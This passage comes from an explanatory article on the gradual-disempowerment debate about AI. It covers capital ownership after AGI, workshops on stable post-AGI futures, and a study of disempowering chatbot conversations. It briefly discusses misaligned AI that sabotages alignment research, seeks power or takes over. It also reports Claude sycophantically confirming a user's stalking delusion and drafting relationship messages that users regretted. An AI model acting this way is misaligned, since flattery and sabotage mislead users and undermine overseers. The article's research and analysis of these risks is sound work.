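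Douglas didn't supply the story, so Roger's challenge remains unanswered. Douglas argued instead that the thesis also matters because gradual disempowerment, like a race between developers, makes an AI takeover more likely. He admitted that the paper had hardly developed this connection. This argument fits Duvenaud's expectation that people will lose some influence slowly and the rest quickly. But a takeover involves misaligned AI, so on this point Douglas is closer to Davidson and Roger than the paper's title suggests.

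### Whether owners would keep their share

Davidson's and Roger's arguments both rely heavily on human owners keeping control of capital. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that owners wouldn't keep that control by default. Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy as his example, while Millidge writes about landowning aristocracies in general. They had the capital and the political power when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor players at best.

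Millidge gives several reasons. Factories and railways were a new kind of capital, so owning land didn't guarantee a share in them. Landowners could have spread their money across the new industries, but most of the growth was in firms that didn't exist yet, and many of those started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits. Landlords also couldn't charge a factory what the site was worth to it. Everyone knew roughly what a field yielded, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly all of a farmer's surplus. But a mill owner knew far better than the landlord what a mill on the same site would earn, and so kept more of the surplus.

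Even a small loss of this kind compounds. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the original owners keep less than half of the value created, in which case their share would fall below 4% after five rounds. Finally, investors have little control over managers, who know the business better and care more about it. He expects this gap to widen when the managers are AI systems.

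People who invest through index funds can already miss new growth. In 2025 someone answering Davidson pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Companies may also be very large by the time they go public. Facebook was worth about $104 billion when it listed its shares in 2012, and the gains up to that point had gone to earlier investors. But those investors were people and human-owned companies. Another participant noted that the legal restrictions apply at least as strongly to AI systems, and so favour the humans who do have access.

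The history of the aristocracy is less clear than Millidge suggests. In the online discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, one reader objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked about the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Some British landowners invested in industry early. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his own mines to Manchester. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest people until about 1880. After that, cheap imported grain and taxes on inherited estates caused much of the decline in landowners' wealth.

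The newcomers who overtook the landowners were also human. Davidson compares AI to the mill, which makes money for its owner, while Millidge compares it to the mill owner. One reader argued that if aligned AI were competitive, people would keep most of what they had, like aristocrats who owned a share of the capital and had the same share of all industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

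### An illustration of how the shares could change

Suppose people own 99% of all capital and AI-run entities own 1%. These numbers are made up, and both groups earn 10% a year. People spend half of their income and save the rest, so their capital grows by 5% a year. The AI-run entities reinvest everything and grow by 10%. Their holdings are equal after t years, when

99 × 1.05^t = 1.10^t,

so t = ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.05), or about 99 years. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

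| Change to the illustration | When AI-run entities catch up with people |
|---|---|
| None | About 99 years |
| Everyone earns 30% a year | About 38 years |
| People save 90% of their income | About 500 years |
| The state takes 50% of AI income in tax | Never |
| People who reinvest everything own 1% of all capital | Never, though the AI share approaches half |

In the original case, people have about 125 times as much capital after 99 years as they started with, but they own half of the economy instead of nearly all of it, which is relative disempowerment.

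The last row is the most useful for judging Davidson's reply. Humans who reinvest everything keep pace with the AI-run entities, so humanity never loses most of the capital. But people who spend half their income end up with almost none of the capital, and a group that started with 1% of everything owns nearly all of the human share. Frugal, rich people overtake everyone else by the same arithmetic that seems to show machines overtaking people.

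This already happens to some extent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell cites the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that rich people's capital grows faster partly because they save more but mainly because they earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, which Piketty attributes to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

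### Why AI systems would own anything

The illustration assumes that AI-run entities already own capital. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to that. An owner can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits, so an AI that owns its earnings has no obvious advantage over one that doesn't. Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent agents, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or companies slowly giving their systems more autonomy.

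AI could also control capital without legally owning it. A person might lend an AI their name and bank account, or shareholders might approve whatever a company's AI recommended because they couldn't judge its recommendations. The shareholders could still receive dividends and sell their shares. They would lose out only if the AI kept reinvesting the profits for purposes they didn't share and they couldn't replace it. That would be either misalignment or a failure of corporate law, and neither follows from competition alone.

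Davidson's argument that AI workers couldn't save is weaker. One critic objected that, by the same reasoning, corporations could never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. Some companies do earn more than their costs and use the money to gain a lasting advantage. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he still expected them to come close.

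### Whether the state would levy the tax

A 50% tax on AI income stops the drift in the illustration because it halves the growth of the AI-run entities' capital. But collecting it would be difficult. The same critic warned that an AI-run organisation could blur consumption, employment and investment. Tax systems often let companies deduct investment from their profits, and the United States lets them deduct the full cost of much equipment in the year they buy it. If companies could deduct everything they reinvested, the AI-run entities in the illustration would owe nothing. The tax would have to apply to their income before deducting investment, or to the capital itself.

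A state that no longer needed its citizens would still want the money, as governments funded by oil do. The tax is therefore more plausible than the payments to citizens that Davidson wants it to fund. If officials kept the revenue, the result would be power concentration. Davidson expects many people to own capital and so not need the payments, but their property rights would depend on the same state.

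### Whether the problem can wait

In his notes, Davidson suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. By the time a coup or an AI takeover is obvious, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will resist attempts to stop it. A gradual loss of influence would give people time to see what was going wrong, and by then they could use much better AI to fix it. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have a strong reason to act.

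He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long enough. Companies could set millions of superintelligent systems that think more than a hundred times faster than people to work on alignment. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would make progress and help build better aligned successors. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, which is the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. Davidson accepts that alignment could remain hard enough for slight misalignment to persist.

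The illustration partly supports him. After 50 years, the AI-run entities own only about 9% of all capital, and the same 50% tax would still stop the drift. But people would need enough political power to pass the tax. Duvenaud told Wiblin that better forecasting, government and coordination have to be in place before it becomes too obvious that there is no longer any benefit in listening to people. If he is right, technical research on the later stages can wait for better AI, but anything that depends on people's bargaining power should happen while employers and governments still need them. That includes deciding who owns AI companies and whether AI can own property.

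### What would follow for policy

If Davidson and Roger are right, the most urgent task is to stop small groups from using AI to take control. The measures in 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* include giving more people access to powerful AI, inspecting models for secret loyalties, and requiring several independent authorisations before a military AI can take extreme action. Wider access would also give the technology to people who would misuse it. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she was excited about making sure several branches of government have the best AI systems. Legislatures and courts could then check an executive that would otherwise know far more than they did.

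Davidson thinks preventing coups wouldn't be enough, because markets and cultural change could concentrate power without anyone trying to seize it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns that even if everyone lived comfortably, society could become static, with a "locked-in ruling caste". On this view, policies that spread ownership become more important and rules that keep humans in every decision less so. Davidson would oppose such rules once there was strong evidence that AI was deeply aligned.

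He proposes that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. That income wouldn't depend on a new budget every year. But if people spent all of their returns, their capital wouldn't grow, and the AI-run entities in the illustration would catch up in about 48 years instead of 99. To protect people's share of the economy as well as their income, the scheme would also have to make them reinvest part of their returns.

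## The workshops on stable futures after AGI

Greenblatt thinks people could keep control by asking AI for advice, and Davidson thinks owners could keep it through their property. Either arrangement would have to withstand competition from rivals for a very long time. Duvenaud and some of his co-authors have organised workshops to look for arrangements that could last that long.

They call such an arrangement a post-AGI equilibrium, a way of organising society after AGI that lasts because no actor gains enough by breaking it. Driving on the left is an equilibrium in Britain because a driver who switches sides alone will probably crash. An agreement among fishing crews to limit their catch is not an equilibrium unless somebody enforces it, because each crew earns more by cheating.

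A good society after AGI might resemble the fishing agreement. Suppose one country spends a fifth of its output on giving everyone a comfortable life, while its rival spends the same share on computing power and weapons. The first country is a much better place to live, but it may lose to its rival. An equilibrium can also be terrible, like a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. In the first announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025), the organisers asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any".

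The first workshop took place in Vancouver on 14 July 2025, alongside ICML. Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit organised it, according to an attendee's notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025). The second took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025, during NeurIPS, and was organised by Duvenaud, Douglas, Kulveit, Maria Kostylew and Stephen Casper, an AI governance researcher at MIT. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asked participants to assume that AI would transform society and that people could control or align it, and then to work out what would happen next. The third workshop was planned for Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026.

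### Why good values might lose

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the first keynote in Vancouver, "Can Goodness Compete?" He gave a longer version in San Francisco the same month, which he published as Carlsmith (2025), *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. By goodness he means things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak, any of which might be a disadvantage in competition. Carlsmith's nightmare is a competition so fierce that everyone has to give up even consciousness, much as a very intense employer gives its staff only enough holiday to keep them working.

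He concedes that human labour won't be competitive in the long run, and thinks people who expect to be employed as priests and poets are avoiding the issue. But human values might still compete. When a parent hires a security guard to protect their children, the parent's values direct the guard's work, and they could direct an AI's work in the same way. This is roughly the future Greenblatt describes. Carlsmith finds it strange and sees many problems with it, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and asks whether goodness would still be at a disadvantage.

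There are two kinds of alignment tax. The familiar kind is the burden of getting an AI to do what its user wants. The other comes from the user's own values. A general who refuses to bomb civilians has fewer options than one who doesn't, even if both have perfectly obedient AI. Carlsmith thinks this is the cleanest way to express what still worries people about gradual disempowerment if they assume alignment is solved. In his dispute with Greenblatt, Krueger expected a lasting tax because people would have to keep checking their AI, but the tax on values would remain even if checking took no effort.

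Carlsmith then separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. One is the multipolar trap, which he calls a negative-sum dynamic. Since nobody wants the bad outcome, everyone has a reason to make a deal. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will help them make one, but Duvenaud is much less sure.

The harder problem is a competitor with no interest in a deal. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption works well against an AI that wants only to make paperclips. A good agent can copy its strategy, and the two can agree not to waste resources, because both want to use them later. Carlsmith contrasts such an AI with "locusts", which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible or, in Duvenaud's summary of the talk, to use all resources to replicate.

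Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would get a fleet to the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maker would think this was crazy, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Locusts would do it, and nobody could talk them out of it, because burning the galaxy is what they want to do. On a journey of a million years, they would arrive about 10,000 years before everyone else. Strategy stealing fails here because a good agent can't copy the locusts without destroying what it was competing for.

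Arriving first matters if territory in space is easy to defend. A commenter on the transcript estimated about an 80% chance that defenders have the advantage. Everything in space is far away, so whoever reaches a resource first could protect it for a small fraction of its value. On that view, ignoring locusts would lose only about 20% of the future's expected value. But the same advantage would protect whatever the locusts reached first, so the estimate holds only if better agents reach most places before them.

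Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages. Good agents may have to protect frail biological humans, while their rivals don't. They may stop to think about whether a strategy causes suffering, while others just pursue it. The most competitive political system could be a tyranny, and he thinks a hundred years of success for liberal democracy is too little evidence to rule that out.

He admits that the locust example is "a little cheat-sy", because he gets to search through all possible values for the ones that would win, and real competition might never produce those. But he sees pressure in that direction, since an agent that wants power for its own sake may beat one that wants power as a means to something else. A company that comes to pursue profit for its own sake can cause trouble even if it is less extreme than the locusts.

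An audience member objected that competition often rewards goodness, because firms have to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to their money. Unconscious machines that care only about staples and paperclips could trade with one another very efficiently, and the result might contain nothing of value. The objection is a good one while people still have most of their wealth, but Carlsmith's reply is strongest if they have already lost it.

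### The price of stopping the locusts

The obvious answer to locusts is to ban their creation, or to stop them growing before they become dangerous. That could mean permanent limits on reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the Greek god Cronus eating his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A body strong enough to enforce such limits could become totalitarian, or just incompetent, and people might have no way to replace it.

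The limits might also fail because the officials and AI systems enforcing them would compete among themselves, and those who cared most about power could rise to the top. A civilisation that had given up growth and weapons would also be at a disadvantage if it met aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith isn't very worried about this, since he suspects that life is extremely rare.

How much control is worth risking depends on how bad the alternative is. Carlsmith argues that a world of locusts might not be worthless. They would have to be intelligent and keep learning, because they would need spaceships. If any sufficiently intelligent, self-aware mind is conscious, there would be a lot of consciousness. He is more doubtful that there would be pleasure or kindness to the weak. Perhaps people would feel about such a world as they do about nature, which is rich and varied but full of suffering. He still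 thinks it could easily be so bad that nobody should let unlimited competition run its course.

He provisionally concludes that society needs the right mix of central control and freedom, an answer he concedes is a bit boring. A questioner pointed out that liberal democracies already do something similar when they regulate capitalism.

Several shorter talks in Vancouver dealt with one side or the other of this choice. Beatrice Erkers, of the Existential Hope programme, compared a future in which countries coordinate to limit AI that acts independently with one that relies on decentralised technology. Casper spoke about models whose weights anyone can download, which would make a ban on any kind of AI much harder to enforce. Fazl Barez of Oxford named four features that make AI useful to authoritarian governments: it takes in huge amounts of data, nobody can see how it reaches its conclusions,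 it acts without human involvement, and it works too fast for democratic oversight. Governments would probably want the same features in AI used for harmless purposes, such as controlling locusts.

### Whether rivalry forces states to treat people worse

In work with Allan Dafoe, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, starts from two fairly uncontroversial claims, that the way a society is organised affects how well its members live and that it also affects how well the society competes. Over time, competition should therefore favour some forms of society over others, whether or not they are good to live in. Even a new technology that looks harmless or helpful can make people worse off by giving harsher societies an advantage.

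Farming may be an example. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. But farming fed more people on the same land, and grain was easy for rulers to store and tax. Foragers who preferred their old way of life often lost their land to larger farming societies. Kulveit and colleagues quote the line "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory" from a 2024 paper on this theory.

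Schaeffer wrote during the talk that he couldn't tell whether it was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. His reaction is understandable, because the starting claims are close to truisms and the argument depends on how strong the competition is. Conquest has rarely wiped out a state since 1945, so badly organised countries can survive for a long time, though they may still copy their rivals out of fear.

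Competition has also made states treat people better. Dafoe's example is Prussia's decision to educate its people. In a 1952 brief on school segregation, the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial discrimination was feeding communist propaganda. But Prussia needed its people as soldiers, and the United States wanted the goodwill of people in other countries. Both motives could weaken if AI did the fighting and the work.

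The next speaker in Vancouver, Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI, responded to MacInnes. He used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones become more common. He argued that if only two states are competing, there is an equilibrium in which they maintain their citizens' welfare. The states might still settle into a worse equilibrium, since a game can have several.

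A simple example, with made-up numbers and not from Patell's model, shows why the number of states could matter. Suppose all states are the same size. A harsh state puts all its spare resources into its military and has a strength of 1. A kind state spends 20% of its spare resources on its citizens and has a strength of 0.8. Attacking is harder than defending, so an attack succeeds only if the attackers are at least 1.5 times as strong as the defenders.

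| Conflict | Attackers' strength relative to defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One harsh state attacks one kind state | 1.25 | The kind state survives |
| Two harsh states attack one kind state | 2.5 | The kind state falls |
| One harsh state attacks two allied kind states | 0.63 | Both kind states survive |
| One harsh state attacks one kind state that spends 40% on its citizens | 1.67 | The kind state falls |

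With two states, the advantage of defending is enough to protect the kind state. A third state can remove that protection by joining the attack or add to it by joining the defence. The last row shows how AI could undermine the result without changing the number of states. If spending on health and education no longer paid for itself by producing better workers and soldiers, a state would lose more strength by providing the same standard of living.

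Patell's condition might roughly fit a world in which only the United States and China have the most advanced AI, but it fits less well if many countries can build or copy that AI. Even a stable balance between two states would protect citizens only from the effects of foreign competition, and rulers could still decide that they no longer needed their own citizens.

### Whether competition can create good values

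Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that owning capital wouldn't protect people, but he was more hopeful about competition in his San Diego keynote, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*. He distinguished "AI monotheism", in which one system becomes far more powerful than everything else, from "AI polytheism", in which perhaps trillions of systems compete. With a single dominant system, everything depends on whether its developers aligned it. Millidge thinks people have hardly begun to work out what would happen with many competing systems.

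The standard fear is Malthusian competition, in which AI systems multiply until each has barely enough resources to survive. Any system that used resources for beauty or kindness would lose to one that didn't, until all of them cared only about reproducing. Millidge first objects that competition in nature hasn't had this result. Plankton have lived under such conditions for a very long time, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet they are still enormously varied and no single kind has replaced the rest.

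One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy can become less successful as it becomes more common. In a textbook example, animals meet in pairs over food worth 2 points. Doves share it. A hawk takes everything from a dove, but two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 10 points. A lone hawk among doves does very well. But once hawks make up 20% of the population, they fight each other so often that hawks and doves both average 0.8 points, and the hawks stop spreading.

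The example also shows what could go wrong with AI. The hawks' share settles at the value of the food divided by the harm from an injury. If a defeated AI system could restore itself from a backup, losing would do it much less harm. Once an injury did no more harm than the food was worth, hawks would take over completely.

Millidge's second objection is that human values came out of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity helps them learn. Many other animals have similar drives. Human cultures turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. Millidge thinks liberalism spread partly because it let people with different beliefs work together, and that societies of AI systems might invent something like it for the same reason.

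He gives several conditions for this. The participants need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They have to benefit from trade, meet repeatedly and remember who cheated. A less obvious condition is that their intelligence must be limited. People follow rules such as "don't steal" partly because they can't calculate every time whether they would get away with it. An AI that could do the calculation might cooperate only as long as it benefited.

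AI could break most of these conditions, though not always for the worse. AI systems that can read one another's internal states might be almost unable to deceive each other. They might also merge and share goals instead of trading, which Millidge compares to single cells joining to form animals. Human empires have stayed limited in size partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes, but an AI ruler could send out copies of itself instead.

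Commenters objected that none of this has to include people. One pointed out that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, which is useful, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another distinguished caring about a friend from finding the friendship useful, because someone who cooperates only for the benefits will betray an ally as soon as circumstances change. A third observed that humans evolved to be good to other humans of similar power, and asked how humans had treated other animals. Millidge largely agreed, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that cooperation among AI systems need not involve humans or resemble what people value.

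This concession matters because people would be much weaker than the AI systems around them and would have little to trade. Millidge suggested using brain-computer interfaces to bring people into the AI economy, and aligning as many systems as possible so that a well-behaved majority could band together against the rest. In Vancouver, Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, had suggested a cheap way to influence that majority. He wants to flood the internet with examples of AI acting on good values, so that later models learn from them, a bit like children learning from moral fables.

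### Ngo's case for unequal relations

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, started from the inequality that Millidge's theory has trouble with in his Vancouver keynote, "Flourishing in a highly unequal world". He argued that future beings will differ enormously in intelligence and power, so people should aim for healthy relations between unequals instead of trying to make everyone equal. His model is the relation between parents and children. Small children can't bargain with their parents or threaten them, but most parents look after them anyway.

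According to Schaeffer's notes, an audience member asked how to get such love and care started. Ngo replied that an earlier version of his idea was an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted. He said he was now trying to combine it with modern egalitarianism and that much work remained.

Parenthood shows that great inequality doesn't have to mean exploitation. But parental care lasts under competition because parents who care for their children have more surviving descendants. An AI that cared for people would gain no such advantage, and if the care took a lot of resources, it might lose to an AI that didn't provide it. Children also grow up, while people might remain dependents forever. And when parents are cruel, other adults can step in. Ngo's proposal describes a relationship worth having, but that relationship needs something like Carlsmith's limits on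 competition to last.

### Prices and the cost of a global income

The discussions in San Diego also covered whether people could afford to live. Anton Korinek, the economist whose wage model features in the debate, argued that it is better to talk about relative prices than about AI lowering costs. If a basket of food falls from $10 to $5 while a worker's wage falls from $20 an hour to $2, the worker has to work for two and a half hours to buy it instead of 30 minutes. Someone whose dividends had doubled could buy four times as much food as before. Cheap software wouldn't help people much if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy.

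Anna Yelizarova leads the Windfall Trust, which prepares for AI's economic effects. She pointed out that a proper basic income for the whole world would be enormously expensive. Paying $10 a day to each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people would cost about $30 trillion a year, around a quarter of global economic output.

A critic replied online that this would be trivial after superintelligence. The critic argued that even 1% of AI companies could give everyone on Earth a much better life, because there would be vast wealth and everything would be far cheaper. The critic guessed that AGI alone could make physical labour ten times cheaper and cognitive labour a thousand times cheaper.

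This assumes a great deal of growth. If 1% of AI companies means 1% of their yearly profits, those profits would have to reach $3,000 trillion, about 26 times today's world output, to pay everyone $10 a day. If all prices fell tenfold, $300 trillion would buy the same things, but that is still more than twice today's output. Korinek's point also applies, because the price of land wouldn't necessarily fall with the price of labour.

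One of the organisers answered that a global income could well be a small share of a future economy, but that reaching that point would take massive taxes, massive growth or both. Governments would have to set up the scheme in advance and hope it survived the upheaval, or wait until afterwards, when the people who needed it would have little leverage. The two sides disagree more about whether anyone could insist on the payments than about whether the world could eventually afford them.

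### What participants thought of the results

After the Vancouver workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected after AGI. He didn't think this meant humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". This is close to a combination of Greenblatt's and Davidson's replies.

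He wished the organisers had pushed the speakers to make more precise predictions, even implausible ones. He thinks experts speculate too little about the future, perhaps because it looks amateurish, and that more precise claims would have shown outsiders how undeveloped the field is. He worried that the workshop would instead make experts seem calm and in control, though a conference about whether to panic would have been neither productive nor popular.

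The shorter talks gave speakers enough time to state a result but hardly enough to defend the assumptions behind it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the recordings of the two keynotes last 29 and 23 minutes, but Patell's lasts six and Yelizarova's five. The programme was also broad, with talks on AI-driven cultural feedback loops, full-stack alignment and democratic institutions. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued that corporations could serve as a laboratory for alignment, since society already struggles to keep them working for the public good. Members of the audience suggested studying how companies drift from their shareholders' interests and what has stopped that drift.

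An attendee in San Diego made a similar complaint, that there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of life after AGI, mainly because it is nobody's job to think about them. An organiser agreed that nobody had a good answer to how the world could be nice for people, but thought participants were starting to converge on useful ways to approach the question. The organiser also noticed a split between people who thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve everything else, and people who thought it was hard and hoped the discussion would persuade the world to halt AGI.

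The plans for the Berkeley workshop included both groups. The announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), listed Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", a title that suggests the kind of positive account Duvenaud had found missing. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption could form part of that account. To be stable, such a future would also need a way to deal with locusts, and with owners who keep their share but leave everyone else with nothing.

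Seb Krier was due to speak on "Coasian Bargaining at Scale". The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, people can settle their conflicts efficiently no matter who holds the legal rights at first. A laundry can pay a factory to stop making smoke, or the factory can pay the laundry for the right to make it. AI negotiators could make many more such deals practical. But the initial rights still determine who pays whom, so low-cost bargaining does little for people who have no rights or property to bargain with.

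The announcement also listed Krueger on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". A pause would give people more time to look for a stable future after AGI while they still have leverage, though it wouldn't produce one.

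## What has been measured so far

The first large study to come out of the debate is about what happens to people who ask a chatbot for advice. This is a more immediate topic than the one the workshop speakers mostly discussed, a world in which AI already does nearly all the work. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Mrinank Sharma led the work at Anthropic, and Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas supervised it. The study is an example of the monitoring that Duvenaud thinks AI companies can do.

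### What counts as disempowerment in a conversation

Sharma and colleagues consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about the forest, which distorts a value judgment. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position, which distorts an action if they send it. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can live by their values just as well as before.

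A transcript rarely shows what somebody really values or what they did afterwards, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these distortions. They rated each conversation from none to severe. For beliefs, an AI might fail to correct a mistaken statistic in a mild case and confirm a user's delusion about a government plot in a severe one. In severe cases of the other two kinds, users systematically leave moral judgments to the AI or let it make many decisions in different parts of their lives.

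To protect privacy, AI models did most of the reading. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated and summarised the rest. The researchers then grouped similar summaries and studied descriptions of the groups.

In a test against human ratings, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human one. This is a lenient standard for rare events, because a moderate case that Opus labels severe still counts as agreement. Opus rated about 4,100 conversations per million as moderate cases of belief distortion and 760 as severe. If 400 of those 760 were really moderate, the true severe rate would be less than half the estimate. The first filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which lowers the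 estimates. The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

### How common the severe cases were

The study puts the potential for severe belief distortion at 0.076% of conversations, which is 760 per million, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic gives the other rates in its own summary of the research:

| What the AI could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
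| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 760 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | About 480 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | About 170 |

Action distortion is the most common kind at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level. People ask an AI whether to send a message far more often than they let it direct their lives. At the severe rate in the first row, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

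The risk was much higher when people discussed their personal lives. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in roughly 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall figures therefore depend heavily on what people use a product for, and an app used mainly for companionship could have a much higher rate than Claude.

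The AI seldom invented falsehoods. More often it agreed too readily, for example by telling users "CONFIRMED" when they said intelligence agencies were stalking them. In relationship advice, it called partners toxic or narcissistic and wrote out full messages for users to send, sometimes telling them to wait three or four hours first. Users usually asked for this and seldom objected. This fits both the thesis's claim that people hand over decisions willingly and Byrnes's worry that an AI can satisfy people's wishes without making them wiser.

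Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. Users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice don't always return to the same conversation to say so.

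### Ratings and the trend over time

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average, for every kind of distortion. The proportion was below average when there were signs that users had already acted against their values or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't their own. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave an above-average proportion of thumbs up, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false.

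Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, but *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea. In this experiment, nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that the researchers had told to argue either for or against it. People whose AI promoted the theory found the AI more informative and collaborative than people whose AI debunked it, and said they trusted AI more. The effect on beliefs was reversible, though, and telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

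These results support the claim that AI companies have an incentive to give people things that are bad for them. They are weaker evidence that training already reflects this incentive. Developers often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 artificial prompts written to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and picked the one the preference model scored highest. This didn't much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model neither strongly discouraged nor strongly favoured them. Training directly on users' ratings might favour them more strongly.

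The trend is harder to interpret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential stayed below 10% but rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. People discussed personal matters more often, but that doesn't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within those topics. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although the rise took several months.

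Another possible explanation is that better models changed which conversations people rated. Suppose that 40 out of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model prevents 300 of those complaints, the disempowering share rises from 4% to 5.7% even though nobody is using the AI differently. So the data don't establish that people are giving up more of their judgment each year. Signs of actual harm also rose in the summer of 2025 but fell towards the end of the period.

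### The gap between individuals and institutions

The study examines single conversations on one company's product, while gradual disempowerment is a claim about economies, cultures and states. Even much better or much worse results would therefore not show whether the thesis is true.

A benefits office whose 1,000 clerks all use AI to draft letters would have a perfect score on the study's measures if the AI never misled them. If the government then replaced 950 of the clerks with software, the remaining 50 couldn't review most decisions, and a minister who wanted to cut off a group of claimants would no longer need the clerks' cooperation. The public would have lost one of its protections against the state, even though no conversation had distorted anyone's beliefs. Conversely, a chatbot could convince thousands of people that their neighbours were spying on them while companies and governments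 still depended on human workers just as much as before.

Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without much situational disempowerment, but they suggest the two are connected. Before people compete with independent AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. Suppose a campaign group lets AI write all its public statements, and the statements drift away from what its members believe. If it produces ten times as much as a group that writes its own, its statements may dominate the debate anyway. The study shows that people sometimes let AI speak for them in ways they regret. The thesis depends on whether those who do so outcompete those who don't, and the study has no data on this.

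Small effects on individuals can also matter more to institutions than large ones. If an AI misleads some voters badly but in random directions, their mistakes partly cancel out in an election. If it pushes every voter slightly in the same direction, the effects add up, but a study of severe cases would miss them.

### Feedback loops between AI and human beliefs

Kulveit and his co-authors proposed tracking AI's part in culture, including the share of what people read and watch that AI produces. They also worried about how culture might evolve once machines shape it. The closest evidence comes from *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which studied what happens when AI learns people's opinions, repeats them to its users, and then learns from the users again.

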